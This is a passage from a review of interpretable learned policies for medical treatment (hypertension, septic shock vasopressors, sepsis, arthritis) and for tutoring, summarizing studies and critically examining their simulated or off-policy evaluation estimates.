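A monotone policy requires a strict ranking of all 196 treatments, although the difference between one drug and another is often tiny. A class-ordered monotone policy needs only a ranking of groups. Garcia and colleagues group treatments by the number of doses and conditions by the type of past event. A patient in a worse group must get at least as many doses as one in a better group, but the doctor may choose any drugs within the treatment group. For a patient with more severe hypertension, the optimal policy prescribes a beta blocker at first and an ACE inhibitor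 after a stroke. The class-ordered policy can do the same, since each is a single dose. The monotone policy has to keep prescribing the beta blocker because the ACE inhibitor ranks lower.

Six conditions and 196 treatments allow about 85 billion monotone policies for a single year, so the researchers find the best one with a mixed-integer program, the type of optimization that Vos and Verwer used for small trees. The best monotone policy depends on which conditions patients start in, whereas an unrestricted optimal policy does not. Suppose healthy patients do best on one drug and stroke survivors on none. A monotone policy can't give both groups their best treatment, so it favours whichever group counts for more.

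The price of interpretability is Garcia and colleagues' name for the cost of readability defined earlier, and here the known model makes it possible to compute it exactly. The researchers did so for survey records that represent 66.5 million Americans aged 40 to 60 with no history of heart disease or stroke:

| Policy | QALYs gained over current guidelines, per 100,000 people | Price of interpretability, per 100,000 people |
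|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 3,262.01 | 0 |
| Class-ordered monotone | 3,246.62 | 15.38 |
| Monotone | 3,246.46 | 15.55 |

The optimal policy gains about 12 days of full health per person over the guidelines, and either restriction reduces that gain by about 80 minutes.

The loss from restricting the policies is this small partly because everyone in the calculation starts healthy. The restriction matters most after a heart attack or stroke, and few people have either within ten years. In a sensitivity analysis on a smaller group, both policies lost about 18 QALYs per 100,000 people. When Garcia and colleagues gave every condition and year equal weight as a starting point, the loss rose to 121 for the class-ordered policy and 129 for the monotone one. Ranking the drugs by their effect on diastolic pressure, which the risk model ignores, also raised the monotone policy's loss, from 18 to 71, but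 raised the class-ordered policy's loss only to about 20.

All these figures come from simulation. The 12-day advantage over the guidelines was calculated with the same model used to optimize the policies, and the guidelines were not written for that model. The researchers also solved a separate problem for each of 4,590 survey records. A doctor could read one patient's plan and find that it makes sense, but a clinic would have no single short rule to adopt for everyone.

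### A two-question tree for septic shock

In septic shock, an infection causes dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors first give norepinephrine, a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels). It is less clear when they should add a second drug, and which one. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock*, used the records of 2,415 intensive-care patients to compare three strategies: norepinephrine alone, adding vasopressin, and adding epinephrine. They summarized the results in a tree of depth two:

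```
Peak vasopressor dose in the past 6 hours at most 0.16?
  yes: Age at most 60?
         yes: norepinephrine alone
         no:  add epinephrine
  no:  Mean arterial pressure at most 57?
         yes: add vasopressin
         no:  add epinephrine
```

The dose is in micrograms per kilogram per minute, after converting all vasopressors to the equivalent amount of norepinephrine. The whole policy fits on a card, and using it requires answering only two questions per patient.

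Because nobody had treated patients according to the tree, the researchers had to estimate how many would have died under it. Their method combines a model that predicts deaths with weights that correct for which patients received which drug.

| Policy | Estimated deaths in hospital within 14 days |
|---|---|
| Tree, scored on the data used to fit it | 27.87% |
| Tree, cross-fitted | 37.89% |
| Epinephrine for everyone | 37.01% |
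| Norepinephrine alone for everyone | 46.67% |
| Vasopressin for everyone | 48.28% |
| Clinicians' own choices | 47.31% |

In cross-fitting, the researchers divide the patients into five groups, build the tree on four and score it on the fifth, then repeat until each group has been the test group. With this method, the tree's apparent advantage over clinicians falls from 19 percentage points to 9. Even a tree with three questions and four leaves can therefore fit chance patterns in the data well enough to look much better than it is.

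Giving epinephrine to everyone did about as well as the tree, so the tree's questions added no measurable benefit. Giving everyone epinephrine isn't a safe choice either. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis on 568 patients in a second database, epinephrine's estimated effect on mortality changed from a reduction of 9.7 percentage points to an increase of 0.7, with an interval from −26 to +28. Patients who received epinephrine in the first database were also more likely to have heart failure (57 percent, compared with 42 percent of those on norepinephrine alone). The analysis adjusts for recorded differences like this one but can't adjust for unrecorded ones.

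The tree is also unstable. When the researchers redrew the sample of patients 2,000 times and refitted the tree, no question came first in more than about 20 percent of the trees. A doctor who reads the printed tree might conclude that the vasopressor dose matters most, but a tree fitted to a slightly different set of patients would probably start with another measurement.

Reading the tree revealed a clinical problem. In the low-dose group, it assigns older patients to epinephrine, which had the highest rates of heart attack and poor limb circulation among drugs of its type in a recent analysis of trials. Zhang and colleagues give this as one reason not to use the tree at the bedside. They describe the tree as a summary of their estimates, not a decision rule.

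### Starting from what clinicians already do

The vasopressor tree could recommend any treatment that appeared effective in the records. Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025) stay closer to current practice in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*. They fit a decision tree that predicts which treatment clinicians choose, so each leaf contains patients whom clinicians treat similarly. The simplest policy based on this tree gives every patient in a leaf the most common treatment there. If 60 percent of the patients in a leaf received drug A, 30 percent drug B and 10 percent drug C, the policy would give A to all future patients in that leaf.

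The idea is that the majority is often right and that some variation between doctors is unhelpful. The new policy is as readable as the tree. It is also easier to evaluate from records than most learned policies, because many past patients received the treatment it recommends.

The researchers tested this on 1,565 patients with rheumatoid arthritis and 11,482 with sepsis. Arthritis patients often stay on the same drug for years, and an ordinary decision tree repeats the same splits for each previous drug. The team therefore used separate trees to predict the first prescription, whether a patient switches drugs, and the new drug after a switch. These trees predicted clinicians' choices in arthritis better than a recurrent neural network given the full history, with an AUC of 94.9 percent against 91.8. In sepsis the network was slightly better, at 88.1 against 86.8.

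Matsson (2025) reports a similar result in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Modeling, Evaluating, and Refining Clinical Decision-Making*. Across four medical tasks, readable models that used recent measurements and a few simple summaries of the patient's history predicted clinicians' choices about as well as black-box models.

To judge the new policies, Matsson and colleagues reweighted past patients, as described in the previous section. They also report the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of equally weighted patients that would provide as much information. If one patient out of 1,000 carries almost all the weight, it is close to 1. These are some of the results, averaged over 50 random splits of the data:

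| Policy | Arthritis, estimated value | Arthritis, effective sample | Sepsis, estimated value | Sepsis, effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' own choices | −1.1 | 779 | 71.6 | 2,297 |
| Most common treatment | 0.7 | 406 | 74.1 | 64 |
| Best past outcome among the three most common | 3.2 | 17 | 85.3 | 7 |
| Deep Q-learning | 0.0 | 5 | 89.3 | 2 |
| Random treatment | 1.7 | 1 | 97.9 | 2 |

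In arthritis, the value is 10 minus a score of disease activity, so higher is better. In sepsis, a survivor counts as 100 and a death as −100. The clinicians' value of 71.6 therefore means about 86 percent of patients survived.

Such estimates can be very misleading. In the last row, choosing sepsis treatments at random is estimated to save 99 percent of patients, a figure that depends on about two patients who happened to receive the random policy's treatments and mostly lived. Deep Q-learning's 89.3 has an equally weak basis, so its lead over clinicians is not evidence that it would treat patients better.

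The estimate for the most common treatment is much more reliable in arthritis, where it has an effective sample of 406 and is better than the clinicians' in nearly all splits. In sepsis, the improvement of 2.5 points is about one more survivor per 100 patients, and the estimates varied far more than that between splits. Matsson and colleagues also tried letting clinicians choose among the three most common treatments in their usual proportions. This raised the effective sample in sepsis to 629, with an estimated value of 75.1, but such a policy has less room to improve on current practice.

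Choosing the treatment with the best past outcome in each leaf looks better still, but the researchers warn that its estimated performance may be too high if doctors chose treatments for reasons missing from the records.

A readable model of current practice can help find such gaps, because doctors can look at the questions in the tree and say which of their own reasons are missing. Matsson's thesis also proposes describing current practice with a small set of typical patients, then showing which of them a new policy would treat differently. A committee could discuss those cases instead of a single average.

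### Changing one thing about standard care

Clinicians who already have a way of working may care less about the whole of a new policy than about how it departs from theirs. Weisenthal, Thurston and Ertefaie (2023), in *Relative Sparsity for Medical Decision Problems*, keep that difference short. Their policy computes the probability of giving a vasopressor from a weighted sum of nine measurements, including blood pressure, heart rate and urine output. They first estimate the weights b that describe clinicians' past choices. Then they look for new weights β that maximize

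estimated reward − λ Σ |βₖ − bₖ|

where the sum runs over the nine measurements. Moving any weight away from the clinicians' value costs λ per unit, so a weight changes only if the change earns more reward than it costs. With a high λ, most weights stay exactly where they were. The researchers choose λ so that the estimated reward is at least two standard errors above that of current care, while ideally only one weight changes.

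They applied the method to about 4,700 intensive-care patients whose blood pressure had dropped. The decision was whether to give a vasopressor between 15 and 30 minutes after the drop, and the reward was the blood pressure at 30 minutes. The resulting policy differed from standard care only in its weight for current blood pressure. The estimated average pressure at 30 minutes rose from 57.5 to 59.9.

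With only one change to explain, the researchers could see that it was odd. Clinicians are more likely to treat patients whose pressure is lower. The new policy almost ignores the current pressure, and the policy that maximizes the reward without any penalty treats patients with higher pressure more. Weisenthal and colleagues suggest two explanations:

- The records may leave out the cause of the low pressure. Patients with sepsis may start with lower pressure than patients who are bleeding, and may also respond less to the drug. The algorithm would then learn to favour patients with higher pressure because they respond better.
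- The reward may be too simple. It counts blood pressure after half an hour and ignores survival and side effects, so treating everyone looks like a good idea.

Both explanations imply that nobody should use the policy yet, and the researchers say such problems need to be resolved before a policy reaches the clinic. As with the asthma rule, people could spot the problem because the weight was visible.

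A short list of changes can also include an irrelevant measurement. In 500 simulated datasets of 1,000 patients, the method selected the most important measurement 97 percent of the time. But it selected each of the seven irrelevant ones in 10 to 12 percent of the datasets, so a clinician might sometimes discuss a change that reflects only noise.

### From the AI Clinician to today's sepsis policies

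Sepsis has become the standard test problem for medical reinforcement learning, partly because researchers have access to large databases of intensive-care records. The best-known policy, the AI Clinician, was published by Komorowski and colleagues in 2018 and recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors. A year earlier, Raghu and colleagues had trained a deep network for the same problem. Matsson and colleagues report that this network recommended lower vasopressor doses for severely ill patients than clinicians gave, and that nobody could easily find out why.

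Critics soon questioned the evaluation more than the algorithms. In 2018, Gottesman and colleagues warned that past records support a reliable estimate of a new policy's performance only if the policy is similar enough to what doctors did. In 2024, Luo and colleagues called for a critical re-examination of reinforcement learning for treatment decisions in general. The random policy in the table above shows why the criticism still applies, since Matsson and colleagues prepared their sepsis data with the AI Clinician's code.

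Later studies have included more hospitals and addressed narrower questions. In *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care*, Drudi, Mollura and colleagues (2024) used 20,496 intensive-care admissions to study how much heart and breathing measurements contribute to a learned treatment policy. In the recent study with the most hospitals, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on 3,608 patients in California to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin, then evaluated it on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals.

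The policy would have given vasopressin to 87 percent of those patients, whereas doctors gave it to 31 percent. It would also have started it earlier, at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 instead of 0.37 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Patients whose treatment matched the policy had 19 percent lower odds of dying in hospital, after adjustment for recorded differences. If 40 percent of patients would otherwise die, odds 19 percent lower would mean that about 35 percent die.

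The policy is not readable in itself, so Kalimouttou and colleagues explained it afterwards with SHAP, which divides the credit for each output among the inputs. They also tested whether hidden differences between patients could account for the result, for example by checking an outcome that vasopressin shouldn't affect. Such checks can reveal some kinds of bias, but they can't replace a trial.

The vasopressor study by Zhang and colleagues, which used two of the same databases, gives reason for caution. It estimated that adding vasopressin for every patient would lead to slightly more deaths than norepinephrine alone, and its tree recommends vasopressin for only 18 percent of patients. The two studies don't contradict each other directly, because one covers a single decision in the first three hours and the other hourly decisions over as many as 120 hours. But a doctor deciding whether to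 give more vasopressin would get very different advice from them.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, trained a neural network to choose daily steroid doses and again used SHAP to explain it. They estimated an average return of 1.94 for the network and 1.84 for clinicians. These values look too high for the rewards that the paper describes. Survival earns 1 and death −1, and 38.6 percent of the patients died, so the final rewards average about 0.23. Daily improvement adds at most 0.15 a day for seven days, so clinicians' average return should be no more than about 1.3. Either the evaluation overestimates returns or the values are on a different scale. In both cases, a difference of 0.10 is weak evidence that the network would save lives.

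### What has been tested on patients

None of these medical studies used its policy to treat anyone. There seems to be no published trial of a readable learned policy for sepsis, high blood pressure or rheumatoid arthritis. Prospective research is rare throughout intensive-care AI. According to *Artificial intelligence to advance acute and intensive care medicine*, a 2021 review found that only 18 of 494 studies were prospective, and most of the 494 were about prediction or classification rather than treatment.

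Doctors test readable policies written by hand. Veeva's *early versus late adjunctive vasopressin in septic shock* lists a randomized trial with 300 participants. In one group, an alert prompts the doctor to start vasopressin when the norepinephrine dose is between 10 and 20 micrograms per minute. In the other, the alert appears between 20 and 35. For a 70-kilogram patient, these ranges are about 0.14 to 0.29 and 0.29 to 0.50 micrograms per kilogram per minute. The learned policy's median norepinephrine dose for starting vasopressin, 0.20, falls in the first range, and the doctors' median, 0.37, falls in the second.

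The trial can therefore show whether it helps to start the drug earlier, as the learned policy generally advises. It can't show whether the policy is better than a fixed threshold, because the policy also uses other measurements to decide who needs the drug. That comparison would require a third group. A one-line threshold is far easier to put into an alert and to defend to an ethics committee, so a learned policy would have to outperform it by enough to justify the extra work.

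### Learned teaching policies in classrooms

Education researchers have tested learned policies on students since at least 2010. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (2025) describes an early example by Chi, VanLehn and Litman, who modelled a physics tutor as an MDP with 16 states. They used the learned policy in a classroom, where it decided, among other things, whether to ask a student to reflect on a problem. A policy for 16 states is a table with at most 16 rows, so a teacher could read all of it, although the study aimed to improve learning rather than to give teachers something to check.

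Later systems used far more information. A 2019 policy for training interpersonal skills used more than 500 features, too many for a readable table, and was learned from only 72 participants. Ju and colleagues (2020) used Q-values, among other things, to identify critical teaching decisions in the logs of 1,148 students of a probability tutor. VIPER uses Q-values in a similar way to find the states where a decision tree must choose the right action. A teacher with limited time could review only the decisions identified as critical.

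The 2025 study is about an online tutoring system that chooses what help to show students who get stuck. The system uses bandit algorithms, a simpler relative of reinforcement learning that judges each action by its own result and ignores its effect on later situations. The researchers estimated the effects of 43,355 help actions on outcomes such as whether students complete their practice. If such a system always shows the best-scoring help for each question, its policy is a lookup table. A teacher can check any entry in seconds, but the table has tens of thousands of entries, too many for anyone to read.

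The strongest evidence that a learned teaching policy can help comes from a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei, reported in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned individual students to two groups. Both had the same lessons and the same chatbot, which answered questions but avoided giving away solutions. One group solved practice problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the other, an algorithm chose the difficulty of each next problem from four levels.

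The algorithm works as follows:

1. It describes a student's knowledge of a topic with three numbers: the initial level, the highest level the student could reach by solving all the problems, and the speed of learning. The first estimate comes from a survey and the student's earlier work.
2. After each problem, it updates the estimate. It takes into account how many serious attempts the student needed and how good the conversation with the chatbot was, as judged by a language model.
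3. It simulates many possible sequences of future problems and picks the sequence that leads to the highest predicted performance.
4. It assigns the first problem of that sequence, then starts again from step 2.

Older tutoring systems often record only whether an answer is right and whether the student has mastered the topic. Beginners rarely write a correct program on the first attempt, often because of a typing error, so in this course such a system would have recorded that they never learned anything.

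The analysis includes 770 of the 1,047 participants. The researchers had set most of the exclusion rules in advance, such as those for students who dropped out or cheated, and they found no significant difference in dropout between the groups. On a written exam without AI help, the adaptive group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average student from the 50th to about the 56th percentile. Chung and colleagues cite estimates that equate this with six to nine months of schooling, but that conversion depends on how much students normally learn in a year and is much less certain than the exam result. Their analysis suggests that the adaptive group learned more because its students were more engaged.

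This policy is only partly readable. Its three numbers have plain meanings, and a teacher could question an estimate that a particular student learns slowly. But the choice of problem comes from a large simulation that nobody can work through by hand. The fixed sequence is completely readable because it is just a list. The trial therefore observed a gap of 0.15 standard deviations between a readable policy and one that is hard to read. A short adaptive rule, such as "move up a level after two problems solved in few attempts", might close part of that gap, but the trial did not include one.

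### Learning from expert tutors

A system can also learn to teach by copying good tutors, without needing a defined reward. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) reports a classroom study of this approach with 104 students. The policy, StuEDM, learned from records of expert tutoring. It was trained to reproduce both the experts' decisions and the mix of situations those decisions lead to, which addresses the weakness of behavioral cloning described earlier. Students choose how the tutor presents the material, and the policy can override their choice.

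The study compared StuEDM with two alternatives. StuCQL also let students choose, but its overriding policy was trained on a large collection of tutoring data using conservative Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning method that learns from past records. In the third group, Expert, the system assigned expert-designed presentation modes without adapting to the student or offering a choice.

Students in all three groups learned a lot. StuEDM had the highest normalized gains (improvement relative to the room for improvement) on all five measures, and its gains were significantly higher than Expert's on four. The tests were one-sided, which makes it easier to reach significance, and each group had only a few dozen students.

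The name "Expert" is also misleading because no expert tutor chose for each student in that group, so the result doesn't show that StuEDM teaches better than a person. StuEDM's students had a choice that the Expert group lacked, and the choice itself may have helped them. The comparison with StuCQL is fairer in this respect because both groups could choose. The training method doesn't require the policy to be readable, and the study measured learning gains but didn't test whether teachers could understand or correct the policy.

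Average gains can also hide differences between students. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* cites a 2024 study in which students who started with lower scores benefited most from a learned teaching policy. A school might prefer this to an equal gain for everyone, but a policy trained to maximize the average gain wouldn't necessarily produce it.

### Why the fields differ, and what readability has changed

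Schools can let an algorithm experiment within a range that teachers already accept, because a badly chosen programming exercise wastes only a few minutes. In Taipei, the algorithm chose only the difficulty of problems that teaching assistants had checked. Medicine has stricter limits because a badly chosen vasopressor can kill, but the vasopressin trial shows that doctors will randomize even patients in shock when they don't know which of two accepted options is better. A learned policy restricted to such options could be tested in the same way. The policies of Matsson and colleagues are the closest candidates, since they recommend only treatments that clinicians already use often for similar patients.

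Readability has influenced how researchers judge their own policies. Weisenthal and colleagues saw a strange weight and began to doubt their data and their reward. Zhang and colleagues saw that their tree assigned older patients a drug with known heart risks, and warned against using it. Garcia and colleagues used doctors' expectations earlier, excluding counterintuitive plans before the search began. But there seems to be no published case in either field in which a doctor, teacher or hospital committee read a learned policy and then accepted, changed or rejected it for use on real people. The teaching policies that reached classrooms were chosen for their expected learning gains.

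The studies above report estimates, some with approximate confidence intervals, but none used a certificate to decide whether to use a policy. The sepsis results are far from supporting such a decision. If an effective sample of 64 is treated as 64 independent patients, the lower bound from Hoeffding's inequality is about 15 percentage points below the estimated survival rate, while the estimated improvement over clinicians is about one point. Even with the effective sample of 629, the bound is about five points below the estimate, and the improvement is less than two points.
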